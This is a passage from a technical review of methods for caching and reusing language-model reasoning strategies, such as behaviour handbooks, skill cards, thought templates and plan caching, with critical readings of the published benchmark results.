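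Cohen's *d* measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread within them, with 0.2 considered small and 0.8 large. Differences due to format reached a *d* of 1.58, while most differences due to subject were below 0.2. On MATH-500, the model trained on multiple-choice problems reasoned bottom-up in 84 percent of its responses, compared with 13 percent for the model trained on free-form problems. The free-form model wrote "wait" 8.8 times per answer, compared with 1.9 times for the multiple-choice model.

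Some of the published *d* values for the effect of subject on MATH-500 must be wrong, because they repeat those from a comparison of two other models. The percentages still support the conclusion. Changing the subject of training changed no pattern's share by more than seven percentage points, while changing the format changed several by more than 50.

The experiment shows that a record of how one model usually reasons may not carry over to a model with different training. It doesn't show that rewording a question as multiple choice changes the strategy, because it varied the training questions and not how users phrase theirs. Model size seems to matter less than training, since versions of Distill-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same distribution of styles.

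### Looking inside the model

The question's text may be a poor predictor of the model's strategy, because the strategy depends heavily on how the model interprets the question. The model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token, might be a better predictor. Researchers read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. If a probe could identify the strategy before the model starts writing, a system could look up the matching entry without generating any reasoning.

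A probe can score well without detecting anything about the reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that researchers usually take each type of reasoning from a different dataset. The datasets differ in vocabulary and layout, so a probe can use those differences to tell the types apart. This is a more severe form of the benchmark problem, because here the dataset completely determines the label.

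*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instead uses hidden states from the prompt and the trace to predict a model's final output, for instance whether it will be harmful. Predicting the output doesn't identify the strategy, since different strategies can lead to the same answer. A convincing test of whether hidden states predict strategy would use questions of one kind that a model solves in several ways, and read the hidden states before the trace begins.

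### Predicting the next step

A system could also predict one step at a time. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) measures how predictable each step is from the one before. It labels the parts of a trace by action, merges neighbouring parts with the same label, and counts how often each action follows each other one. If P(b | a) is the share of times that action *b* follows action *a*, and π(a) is the long-run share of action *a*, the average uncertainty about the next action is

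H = −Σ π(a) Σ P(b | a) log₂ P(b | a)

A low value means that the same few sequences keep recurring. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) finds such sequences in reasoning models, which alternate between exploring an idea, monitoring their progress and verifying results. Ordinary models mostly move forward without these loops. But these sequences are also too general to store as strategies, because they indicate that a check comes next without specifying what to check.

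Predictions are more useful when each step is a concrete action. Kim and colleagues built AgenticCache for agents that transport objects, cook and assemble puzzles in simulated environments. These agents choose one short plan after another. When GPT-5 chose the plans, "put into container" followed "go grasp target" in 59.7 percent of cases. Even if the same plan followed in all the other cases, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.97 bits, almost as much as the 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

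AgenticCache stores pairs of consecutive plans. With each pair it records the circumstances in which the pair has occurred, such as how many objects the agent was holding. When a plan ends, the system looks up the plans that have followed it before and discards any that don't match the current circumstances. It then picks the one with the highest score:

score = (times this plan followed the last one) × (times the model confirmed this plan ÷ times it was a candidate)

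If "put into container" has followed "go grasp target" 12 times, and the model confirmed it in nine of the ten lookups where it was a candidate, its score is 12 × 0.9 = 10.8. A plan that followed 14 times but was confirmed in only half of its lookups scores 14 × 0.5 = 7, so the agent puts the object into the container.

While the agent carries on, a language model receives a description of the situation and picks a plan. If the agent is already following that plan, the system raises the pair's counts and sends no more queries until the plan ends. Otherwise, the system lowers the counts of the mistaken pair, stores the correction and, if the model's plan can still be carried out, switches the agent to it. When the lookup finds nothing, the agent waits for the model.

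Without the correction, agents that followed the common patterns did much worse than agents that used GPT-5 for every plan. On the transport task, a fixed cache with no background model succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for the full system. Switching plans in progress contributed more than updating the stored counts.

Kim and colleagues tested AgenticCache on four benchmarks with three sizes of GPT-5. On average, it cut running time by 65 percent and token use by 50 percent compared with agents that waited for the model at every step. They also report that success rates rose by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because of gains with the smaller models.

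| Model | Average success without cache | Average success with AgenticCache | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.4% | 96.1% | 24.7 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 39.4% | 79.5% | 40.1 points |

Part of the smaller models' gain probably comes from GPT-5, because Kim and colleagues filled the cache before these tests with plan pairs from successful GPT-5 runs on other episodes. On the puzzle task, GPT-5-nano went from zero to 100 percent, but in only nine test episodes. They also tried an empty cache on the transport task. In longer episodes, GPT-5-nano still improved from 42.8 to 62.8 percent and GPT-5-mini from 62.8 to 69.4 percent, while GPT-5 fell from 82.2 to 80.6 percent.

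The lookup returned a plan 39 to 46 percent of the time in the cooking task, and at least 73 percent of the time in the most regular environment. Kim and colleagues call all of these hits, although some of the plans were unsuitable and would count as false hits in this report. In a separate test with GPT-5 in the background, the agent's plan matched the one GPT-5 would have chosen at that moment about 76 percent of the time. Agents with a cache still succeeded about as often as those without one, because they could usually abandon a bad plan before it did much damage.

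The agents also had very few plans to choose from. After thousands of steps, each cache held between 5 and 37 pairs and took up a kilobyte or less. Kim and colleagues expect an agent's next plan to be harder to predict in open-ended exploration or creative problem-solving. A written solution to a new mathematics problem has far more possible next steps than an agent moving objects into containers.

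### Whether the usual strategy is a good one

Even if a strategy is predictable, it may not be worth storing. In Lee and colleagues' data, responses that were broad, top-down and immediate were more often correct, yet Distill-R1 took the immediate approach in only 8 to 23 percent of its responses. Mondorf and Plank similarly found that Mistral-7B started from an assumption in 35 percent of its responses, although it often made mistakes when it did. It built chains of if-then statements, a more reliable strategy for it, in 10 percent. A cache of a model's most frequent strategies would preserve its reliance on less accurate ones.

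These comparisons don't prove that another strategy would have done better. An easy question, for example, may lead a model both to answer immediately and to answer correctly. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined this problem with 15,282 traces from 15 models, some of which also process images. They used GPT-4o to mark which of nine behaviours each trace contained, then calculated each behaviour's "lift", the accuracy of traces with the behaviour minus the accuracy of traces without it.

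Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often than ordinary models did. In the text-only models, these behaviours had lifts of 12, 1 and −14 percentage points respectively. Well-calibrated confidence, meaning certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning, had a lift of 80 points but was no more common in reasoning models. That lift may be inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it judged the traces and could have mistaken correctness for good calibration. It marked only 3 percent of lucky guesses as well calibrated, which suggests that it wasn't judging calibration by correctness alone, although it also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

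To remove the effect of difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B solve each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces on the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, traces with self-correction now had a 27-point advantage, while expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. Self-correction therefore looks more useful when the problem is held constant, perhaps because models correct themselves more on hard problems. The comparison requires problems on which some traces show a behaviour and others don't, so here too the exact problem didn't fully determine how the model reasoned.

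*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests strategies directly by giving 15 models five styles of reasoning and measuring how well they do with each. Chain-of-Thought works through every step in prose, Chain-of-Draft uses short notes, and Sketch-of-Thought uses compact symbols. Tree-of-Thought explores several branches, and Algorithm-of-Thought tries a path and backtracks if it fails. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. Game24 asks for an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, and LogiQA tests logical deduction.

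| Method | AIME | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Game24 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | 24.4 | 76.4 | 92.4 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| Chain-of-Draft | 25.6 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 23.4 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 24.4 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 23.2 | 75.2 | 91.6 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 47.8 |
| Algorithm-of-Thought | 23.4 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 15.4 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
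| Supervised selector | 24.6 | 79.4 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Reinforcement selector | 27.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

The style hardly matters on GSM8K but makes a difference of 22 points on LogiQA. No style is best on every task, so there is something to gain from choosing well. (The CommonsenseQA figures need caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues put the best average for models of this size at about 6 percent, which can't be squared with the table.)

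The last two rows show the results of Guo and colleagues training the model to choose a style for each question. The supervised selector, trained on examples of which style had worked on which question, learned superficial preferences and did slightly worse than using Chain-of-Draft every time. The reinforcement learning selector tried styles and was rewarded for correct, short answers. It averaged 58.8 percent, which also beats the 55.2 percent from using the best fixed style on each task.

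More than half of that last advantage comes from Game24, where the selector generated a new style in about 12 percent of attempts. One new style was to combine two of the numbers first and then look for a useful target with the rest, which is closer to a procedure than any of the five original styles. A cache that picks whatever worked on similar questions resembles the supervised selector, so it may need feedback on its own choices to do better than a single good default style.

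## Storing strategies as written advice

A useful cache entry has to contain a method, not just a label such as "top-down". The simplest way to store a method is to write it as a sentence or a short list of steps, then add that text to the prompt when a suitable question arrives. This works with any model that follows instructions, including commercial ones that customers can't modify. Buffer of Thoughts, an early system of this kind from 2024, stores outlines of past solutions and retrieves one for each new problem. Later systems vary how the advice is written and chosen, and sometimes put it inside the model's own reasoning.

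### Writing the handbook

Didolkar and colleagues, who did their work at Meta, have a reasoning model write its own handbook:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It rereads its solution and writes a reflection on whether the answer and the reasoning are correct, and on what advice would have shortened the work or prevented mistakes.
3. It turns the problem, the solution and the reflection into a list of "behaviours", each with a name and a one-line instruction.
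4. A program adds the behaviours to the handbook.
5. When a new question arrives, the program retrieves some of the behaviours and puts them in the prompt with the question.

One entry, behavior_complementary_probability, reads: "Use the complement when it's simpler than calculating direct probability." For example, to find the chance of at least one six in four throws of a die, a solver can subtract the chance of no sixes from 1 instead of adding the chances of exactly one, two, three and four sixes.

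The handbook's entries vary a lot. Some state facts, such as the rule that two vectors are perpendicular if their dot product is zero, although Didolkar and colleagues present the handbook as a store of procedures. Others are reminders that apply to almost any problem, such as to follow the correct order of operations.

Some entries generalise badly from the problem they came from. One behaviour extracted from AIME 2024 is to count the configurations of a grid as 2 to the power of (rows + columns), "adjusted for constraints". This works for a puzzle with a two-way choice for each row and each column. But if each cell can be black or white independently, the exponent should be rows × columns, so a 3 × 3 grid has 512 colourings, not 64. A divisor rule that mentions only two exponents also generalises badly. The researchers extracted behaviours for their main mathematics handbook from every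 trace, whether or not its answer was correct.

In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such errors with a stricter format. Each "skill card" has fields for when the skill applies, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and where the method can fail. A stronger model writes the cards from both failed and successful attempts, and a validation step discards cards that copy the numbers or the answer from the original problem. The lookup key is the original question plus 10 to 20 keywords.

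### Fewer tokens at similar accuracy

For their first test, Didolkar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (R1-Llama-70B below) extract 785 behaviours from 1,000 training questions in the MATH dataset. They tested the handbook on MATH-500. Every MATH question has one of seven subject labels, and the program retrieved behaviours from the question's subject, so it didn't have to identify the right strategy from the question's wording.

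AIME competition questions have no subject labels, so the program retrieved the 40 behaviours whose embeddings were closest to that of the new question. The AIME handbook contained 1,457 behaviours from the 60 questions of 2022 and 2023, and the test questions came from 2024 and 2025.

R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B solved the test questions with and without the behaviours. With the behaviours, they used up to 46 percent fewer tokens at similar or higher accuracy. Didolkar and colleagues don't give an average reduction. They graph accuracy at each token budget but don't list the values. They say that at budgets above 8,192 tokens, the behaviours left accuracy about the same or slightly higher and mainly helped by shortening the traces.

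The budget in these tests is a hard limit on how much the model can write. A model that writes less is more likely to reach an answer before the limit, so better accuracy at a small budget doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

The behaviours also make the prompt longer. Didolkar and colleagues argue that this adds little time or expense, because models process input quickly and providers charge less for it than for output, but they don't measure either. If each behaviour takes about 30 tokens, forty behaviours add about 1,200 input tokens, which cost as much as 240 output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's prices. That is small compared with an AIME trace of several thousand tokens.

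For MATH, the handbook has 91 to 144 behaviours per subject. If the program supplies all of them, the added input costs about as much as 550 to 860 output tokens, which could cancel the saving on an easy question. Prompt caching would cut this cost to about a tenth, since every question on a subject gets the same list. It would help much less with AIME, where each question gets a different selection. Fine-tuning a model on traces that use the behaviours avoids the added input.

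### Advice from the same question

The second experiment tests whether a model can improve its own answers. R1-Llama-70B first attempts an AIME 2024 question with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In the baseline, the model then reads this attempt, criticises it and writes a better one. In the other version, it extracts behaviours from its attempts and uses them to solve the question again. With a limit of 16,384 tokens for the new solution, accuracy was up to 10 percent higher with the behaviours than in the baseline.

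The comparison gives the behaviours an advantage, because they come from 16 attempts and the baseline uses only one. A fairer baseline would also have used 16. Sixteen attempts can take 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the baseline, and the reflections and extractions take more. The final solutions were also longer with behaviours than without.

This shows that a model can turn unfinished work into useful notes, but it doesn't test a reasoning cache. The notes come from the same question the model is trying to answer, and a cache would need them to help with other questions.

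### Building a template from stored steps

Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-of-Thought*, store individual steps so that a system can combine parts of different solutions. They took about 3,340 solution outlines, or templates, from an existing dataset and made each step a node in a graph. Some links connect each step to the next one in its template, and others connect steps with similar embeddings, even across templates. Two embeddings count as similar if their cosine similarity, *s*, is at least 0.70, which the program rescales to 0.85 using (*s* + 1)/2.

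For each new question, the program walks through this graph and assembles a template:

1. It keeps only steps whose tags match the type and subject of the question.
2. It picks a starting step by the score 0.8 × (similarity to the question) + 0.2 × (1 if the step opens a template, otherwise 0).
3. It scores every step linked to the current one by its similarity to the question, adds 1 if the step comes next in the same template, and moves to the step with the highest score.
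4. It repeats this until the template has eight steps, the best score falls below a threshold or no linked steps remain.

The researchers tagged the test questions by hand, so people did part of the work of recognising which strategies might fit.

The 1 added in the third step strongly favors staying in the current template. Suppose the next step in that template has a similarity of 0.3 to the question, and a linked step from another template has a similarity of 0.9. Their scores are 1.3 and 0.9, so the walk stays in the current template. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, a step from another template can't score highest until the current template runs out of steps. By this formula, the program mostly copies one stored solution from the starting step onwards and recombines steps much less than Ahmed and colleagues describe.

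They tested the finished template in two places. One version puts it in the prompt. The other puts it in the model's reasoning, which Qwen3 models write between two markers that separate it from the final answer. The template goes after the opening marker, as if the model had written it.

The table gives accuracy and average output tokens over four mathematics competitions (AIME 2023 to 2025 and AMC 2023), with each competition weighted equally.

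| Model | No template | Template in the prompt | Template in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.6%, 9,811 tokens | 15.7%, 10,299 tokens | 5.4%, 3,399 tokens |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.2%, 10,389 tokens | 41.6%, 11,054 tokens | 31.9%, 7,661 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6%, 9,330 tokens | 65.2%, 10,149 tokens | 66.6%, 8,153 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7%, 10,531 tokens | 67.5%, 10,797 tokens | 62.5%, 9,335 tokens |
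| Qwen3-14B | 77.2%, 8,935 tokens | 74.0%, 9,685 tokens | 68.9%, 8,859 tokens |

All five models wrote slightly more with the template in the prompt than without it. They wrote less when the template was in their reasoning instead, but only Qwen3-4B did so without losing accuracy. The smallest model's output shrank the most, by 65 percent, while its accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 42.5 to 15 percent.

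These figures don't support Ahmed and colleagues' claim that savings reach 40 percent with no loss of accuracy. Their discussion also gives Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 83 percent with the template in its reasoning, but their detailed results average 62.5 percent. Judging from the percentages, each competition seems to have had only 15 to 40 questions, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

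They attribute the shorter traces to less switching between approaches, which they measure by counting words such as "however", "alternatively" and "instead". The count fell by 82 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, the model that lost most of its accuracy. These words also introduce corrections, so the template may have made the model less likely to notice its mistakes. This explanation is plausible because Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces on the same problem and found that self-correction was associated with higher accuracy.

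Buffer of Thoughts did badly in the same tests. With Qwen3-4B, it used 35,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, input and output combined, and was less accurate than the model without any template. Researchers with a competing method ran these tests, using models released after Buffer of Thoughts.

### Using advice from another task

Cached advice is more valuable if it works beyond the task it came from. Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *When Thoughts Meet Facts*, tested this with questions whose answers depend on several documents. Their prompts contain up to 128,000 tokens of documents and a set of "thought templates". One template, for questions about a landmark in a company's home city, has three steps: identify the company, find the city where it is headquartered, and recall famous buildings there.

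A model writes the templates from 50 training questions and their correct answers. The system puts the whole set in the prompt, and the model picks the ones it needs, without a separate lookup. The researchers then improve the templates by trying them on more training questions. Each template's score is the sum of the model's results on the questions where it used that template. For each low-scoring template, a second model compares the wrong answers with the correct ones and decides whether to keep, fix, extend or discard it.

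The most informative test uses CRAG, a set of varied factual questions, some about obscure subjects. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 templates from CRAG itself or from one of two other datasets. FanOutQA is a similar set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, while Housing QA asks legal questions about statutes. The measure is F1, which combines the share of the model's answer that appears in the reference answer (precision) with the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's (recall):

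F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Eiffel Tower" and the model answers "Eiffel Tower in Paris", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the scale below.

| What Claude received besides the question | F1 on CRAG |
|---|---|
| Documents | 17.32 |
| Documents and templates from Housing QA | 18.29 |
| Documents and a request to think step by step | 18.86 |
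| Nothing | 20.49 |
| Documents and templates from FanOutQA | 21.74 |
| Documents and templates from CRAG | 30.08 |

CRAG's own templates add 12.8 points over documents alone, while templates from FanOutQA add 4.4 and those from Housing QA add 1.0. Documents alone are a weak baseline, because Claude did better without them. FanOutQA's templates beat the no-document result by only 1.3 points, close to the variation between runs, and Housing QA's templates fall below it. Little of the benefit therefore transferred between tasks, even similar ones. Jeong and colleagues claim only that templates are reusable within a task.

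Even the gain from CRAG's own templates may not come entirely from better strategies. The templates come from questions with known answers, and the researchers revise them to raise F1. The model could therefore learn from them what CRAG's answers usually look like, such as how long they are or which kinds of landmark count. This would raise the score on CRAG but help little elsewhere.

Templates transferred better between models than between datasets. On MuSiQue, another dataset of questions that require several passages, Claude scored 63.87 with documents alone and 73.30 with its own templates. With templates written by Gemini and GPT-4.1, it scored 70.94 and 70.11, which is 75 and 66 percent of the gain from its own templates. All three models wrote their templates for the same dataset, so the result fits the idea that the useful content is specific to the task.

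Within a task, a few templates were reused for many questions, while most were rarely used. Of the ten pairs of templates that most often appeared together on MuSiQue, seven combined templates from different training questions. Templates written from the test questions themselves raised Claude's score to 78.49, so advice that fitted the questions more closely could still improve the score.

Zhao and colleagues also found that advice has to come from a close match. They tested libraries of different sizes on 500 mathematics questions from the DeepMath dataset, retrieving the best-matching card for each question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 90.6 percent correctly without cards, 85.2 percent with a library of 2,500 cards, and 91.2 percent with 93,000. The best match in the smaller library was apparently often a poor one. A second model, ByteDance's Doubao, scored 92.8 percent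 without cards, 91.2 percent with the smaller library, and 92.6 percent with the larger one, differences small enough to be chance.

The researchers then built a separate library of 7,616 cards from older competition problems and tried it with five models on 120 questions from recent contests. Average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. On the first AIME paper of 2024, it rose by 2.5 points and the models wrote 11 percent fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and a university-run contest from November 2025, accuracy fell slightly and the models wrote 1 to 3 percent more tokens.

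### Whether the savings come from reuse

Reasoning models write many unnecessary steps, so anything that makes them stop sooner can save tokens. A page of short, confident instructions might do this even if the advice didn't help them solve problems.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) shows that a crude intervention can shorten a model's responses without any stored advice. The researchers made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B less likely to write eight words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". On MATH-500, the model wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per response with almost no loss of accuracy.

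To show that reuse saves tokens, an experiment should compare stored advice with a plain request for brevity and with irrelevant advice of the same length. Didolkar and colleagues report neither control. In their reflection prompt, they also ask how each missing behaviour would have shortened the answer, so the handbook may be biased toward advice that leads to short answers. However, in the self-improvement experiment the model wrote more with behaviours than without them, so behaviours don't always act as a request for brevity.

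Zhao and colleagues combine skill cards with a request for brevity in their main mathematics tests. The standard prompt asks for concise reasoning, the Doubao version sets a token limit, and the GPT-OSS-120B version allows at most five words per step. The coding tests show the cards' effect more clearly because their prompts contain only the cards and the problem. The table shows how each model's output changed relative to a prompt without cards.

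| Model | Mathematics: tokens | Mathematics: accuracy | Coding: tokens | Coding: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −18.5% | +0.7 points | −15.5% | −0.3 points |
| Doubao Seed | −59.1% | −0.2 points | −10.3% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −22.4% | no change | +1.9% | +4.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −20.6% | +1.8 points | −33.9% | +2.4 points |

Without a request for brevity, Doubao's saving is much smaller and GPT-OSS-120B's disappears. Brevity may not explain the whole difference, because the task and the version of Doubao also change between the two halves of the table. But in a separate comparison of retrieval methods, whose description mentions no request for brevity, cards saved the newer Doubao model no tokens on average. On 1,000 mathematics problems, it averaged 2,240 tokens both without a card and with the best-matching one, and its accuracy fell from 95.9 to 95.5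 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also tried brevity requests without cards. On the hardest problems, these lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy below its normal level, while requests with cards raised it from about 45 to 80 percent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers defined hard problems as those with very long normal traces. Some of those traces were long by bad luck, and a second attempt would tend to be shorter and more accurate even with the same prompt. Comparing brevity requests with and without cards avoids this problem, since both are second attempts. That comparison suggests that cards prevent some of the mistakes that brevity causes.

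Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects more clearly in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first ask for brief reasoning and then add "memories", summaries of earlier solutions that include the problem type, the strategy and the critical operations. The table shows accuracy and average output for three reasoning models on AIME 2024.

| Model | Normal prompt | Brevity request | Brevity request and memory |
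|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0%, 2,734 tokens | 55.0%, 2,106 tokens | 61.7%, 2,117 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 75.8%, 8,658 tokens | 49.2%, 7,533 tokens | 85.0%, 7,365 tokens |
| o4-mini | 74.2%, 4,548 tokens | 70.8%, 3,901 tokens | 75.0%, 4,031 tokens |

The request alone cut output by 13 to 23 percent. Adding a memory changed the length by no more than about 3 percent, so nearly all of the reduction came from the request. The memory raised accuracy by 4 to 36 points, which makes the shorter reasoning usable.

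Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, gave longer answers when memories were added to a brevity request. The request alone cut its solutions on MATH from 569 to 100 tokens, and accuracy fell from 72.8 to 43.0 percent. Adding memories brought accuracy back to 71.0 percent, but it lengthened the solutions to 460 tokens and the prompt from 106 to 1,773 tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do with GPT-6 Astra, using memories costs 38 percent more than using the normal prompt and is slightly less accurate.

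Zhang and colleagues also tested randomly chosen memories on MATH-500. Accuracy was 43.0 percent with only a request for brevity, 50.2 percent with random memories and 56.2 percent with the best retrieval method, so random memories provided more than half of the gain. Because they still came from solved mathematics problems, they weren't completely irrelevant. The comparison doesn't include output length, so random memories may have helped by making the model write more.

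Zhao and colleagues tested irrelevant advice by giving mathematics cards to models that were classifying short texts, for example by sentiment or news topic. Costs rose by an average of 76 percent for Doubao and 59 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy fell by 1 point for Doubao and rose by 1.75 points for GPT-OSS-120B. These tasks need little reasoning, so the test can't show whether irrelevant advice would shorten a long reasoning trace.

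If reusing a strategy by itself shortened reasoning, it should do so most when the strategy is certain to fit. Ahmed and colleagues created this situation by changing the numbers in AIME and AMC problems, building a graph only from these variants, and testing four models on the originals. With the template in the prompt, output length changed by −1.1, −7.9, +0.9 and less than +0.1 percent. Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points for three models and fell by 3 for the other. The advice apparently helped most of the models get more answers right, but they wrote about as much as before. Moving the template from the prompt into the reasoning cut output by 21 to 57 percent, but accuracy fell for three models and stayed the same for one.

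The evidence for savings is better outside competition mathematics. In the coding tests, Gemini-3-Flash wrote 16 percent less with cards, and GPT-4o-mini wrote 34 percent less. Ahmed and colleagues found similar savings on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a graph built from explanations of similar questions. With a template in the prompt, the three largest Qwen3 models wrote 12 to 19 percent less and were 2 to 3 points more accurate. Their percentages imply that each model answered fewer than 70 questions, so the accuracy gains amount to one or two extra correct answers. In both cases the advice shortened the output without a request for brevity, but neither test included irrelevant advice of the same length, which might also have shortened it.

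## Storing strategies as plans and programs

A large model given written advice still has to read it and write a reasoning trace. If the strategy is instead stored as a plan that a smaller model can follow, or a program that a computer can run, the system can skip the large model. This can save much more computation, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. A large model that reads the faulty divisor rule, which covers only two exponents, may notice that 30 has three prime factors. A program with the same rule returns 4 divisors for 30 instead of 8, with no error message.

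### Making a tool from three examples

An early version of the idea comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. They had GPT-4 write one Python function for each of six tasks:

1. GPT-4 reads three solved examples and writes a function meant to solve any question of that kind. If the code doesn't run, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
2. GPT-4 turns three more questions into calls to the function and checks the results. If a check fails, it may correct the call but not the function.
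3. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives the function with the sample calls and turns each new question into a call.

One task gives clues about five objects and asks for their order. GPT-4's function tries all 120 possible orders and keeps the one that fits the clues, so GPT-3.5 only has to translate the clues into code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 240 new questions per task. Without the tool, the models reasoned in writing on the first four tasks, and on the last two they saw a few solved examples and answered directly.

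| Task | GPT-3.5 without the tool | GPT-3.5 with the tool | GPT-4 without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 a written solution by GPT-4 instead of the function. Accuracy was 36.8 percent on ordering objects and 63.2 percent on tracking them, far below the results with the tools. For these tasks, the benefit came from running the method as code. The gap would probably be smaller with current models, because a 2023 language model made many mistakes on these tasks that a program doesn't make.

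Cai and colleagues chose tasks in which every question needs the same algorithm, so any working tool would be reusable. Even then, GPT-4 produced a working tool for ordering objects in only three of five attempts. GPT-3.5 failed in all five, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

A third model chose the tool for each question in a mixed stream. It picked the right tool 95 percent of the time and was 96 percent accurate at deciding whether a question needed a new one. But the questions came from tasks that are easy to tell apart, such as sorting words and scheduling meetings. Questions about divisors would be harder to separate from questions about square divisors.

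### Plans for a smaller model to follow

Many requests can't be answered by a fixed program because the answer depends on a document or a website. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, store plans for such cases. Their main system has two parts. A planner, GPT-4o, decides what information to look for, and an actor, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, finds it in the document. The planner can't see the document, and it accounts for almost all of the cost. Agentic Plan Caching (APC) replaces it when a suitable plan exists:

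1. GPT-4o-mini reduces the request to a keyword that describes its general purpose.
2. The system looks for exactly the same keyword in the cache.
3. On a hit, Llama-3.1-8B adapts the stored plan to the request and sends instructions to the actor.
4. On a miss, GPT-4o makes the plan as usual.
5. After a miss, a program removes the long explanations from the record of the work, and GPT-4o-mini removes names and numbers. The system stores the remaining template under the keyword.

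One request is for Costco's working capital ratio in 2019, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. GPT-4o requests the two amounts from the actor, receives 23,485 and 23,237 million dollars, and divides them to get 1.01. The template keeps the steps of requesting the two amounts and dividing the first by the second. When someone asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021, the keyword is again "working capital ratio", so Llama follows the template. The actor finds 12,540 and 10,521 million dollars, and the answer is 1.19.

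Zhang and colleagues say the system makes a template only after a correct answer. However, their pseudocode doesn't include a correctness check, and outside a benchmark the correct answer usually isn't available. A flawed plan could therefore enter the cache and affect every later request with the same keyword.

The table shows the total cost and the accuracy on each set of questions. FinanceBench has questions about company accounts, TabMWP about tables of numbers, and QASPER about research papers. GAIA contains varied tasks that require web searches and other tools. The small planner for GAIA was GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a system without a cache that sends enough randomly chosen questions to the small planner to match APC's cost.

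| Task | Large planner only | Small planner only | APC | Random choice at APC's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | $4.03, 91.0% | $0.21, 54.0% | $1.86, 85.5% | 70.0% |
| TabMWP | $3.35, 83.0% | $0.19, 55.5% | $2.03, 82.0% | 71.5% |
| QASPER | $2.14, 58.0% | $0.21, 53.0% | $0.78, 57.0% | 54.5% |
| AIME 2024 | $1.14, 64.5% | $0.65, 48.4% | $0.85, 61.3% | 55.0% |
| AIME 2025 | $1.34, 61.3% | $0.60, 48.4% | $0.81, 58.1% | 52.1% |
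| GAIA | $69.02, 37.6% | $3.16, 19.4% | $16.27, 37.0% | 23.0% |

APC cut costs by an average of 50 percent and kept 97 percent of the large planner's accuracy. It also beat random choice on every task, so the benefit doesn't come only from using a cheaper model more often. Part of the benefit may arise because common requests, which are more likely to hit the cache, are also easier. On the AIME sets, which have only about 30 questions each, APC's advantage over random choice is about two questions.

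On FinanceBench, 46 percent of lookups were hits, similar to the lowest rates that Kim and colleagues found for simulated agents. GPT-4o handles misses as it would without a cache, so the 5.5-point loss in overall accuracy must come from the hits, which means a loss of about 12 points on those questions. Zhang and colleagues report that APC is about equally accurate on hits and misses, but that is compatible with a loss on the hits if those questions are easier.

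Much of the loss seems to come from the small planner. With Qwen-2.5-7B in place of Llama, APC scored 90.0 percent on FinanceBench, one point below GPT-4o, and cost slightly less.

### Keywords and similar questions

APC uses keywords because the similarity of two questions is a poor guide to whether they need the same plan. Questions about Costco's debt and Costco's working capital share a company name but need different figures. Zhang and colleagues found that keyword lookup produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than lookup by question similarity across a range of thresholds.

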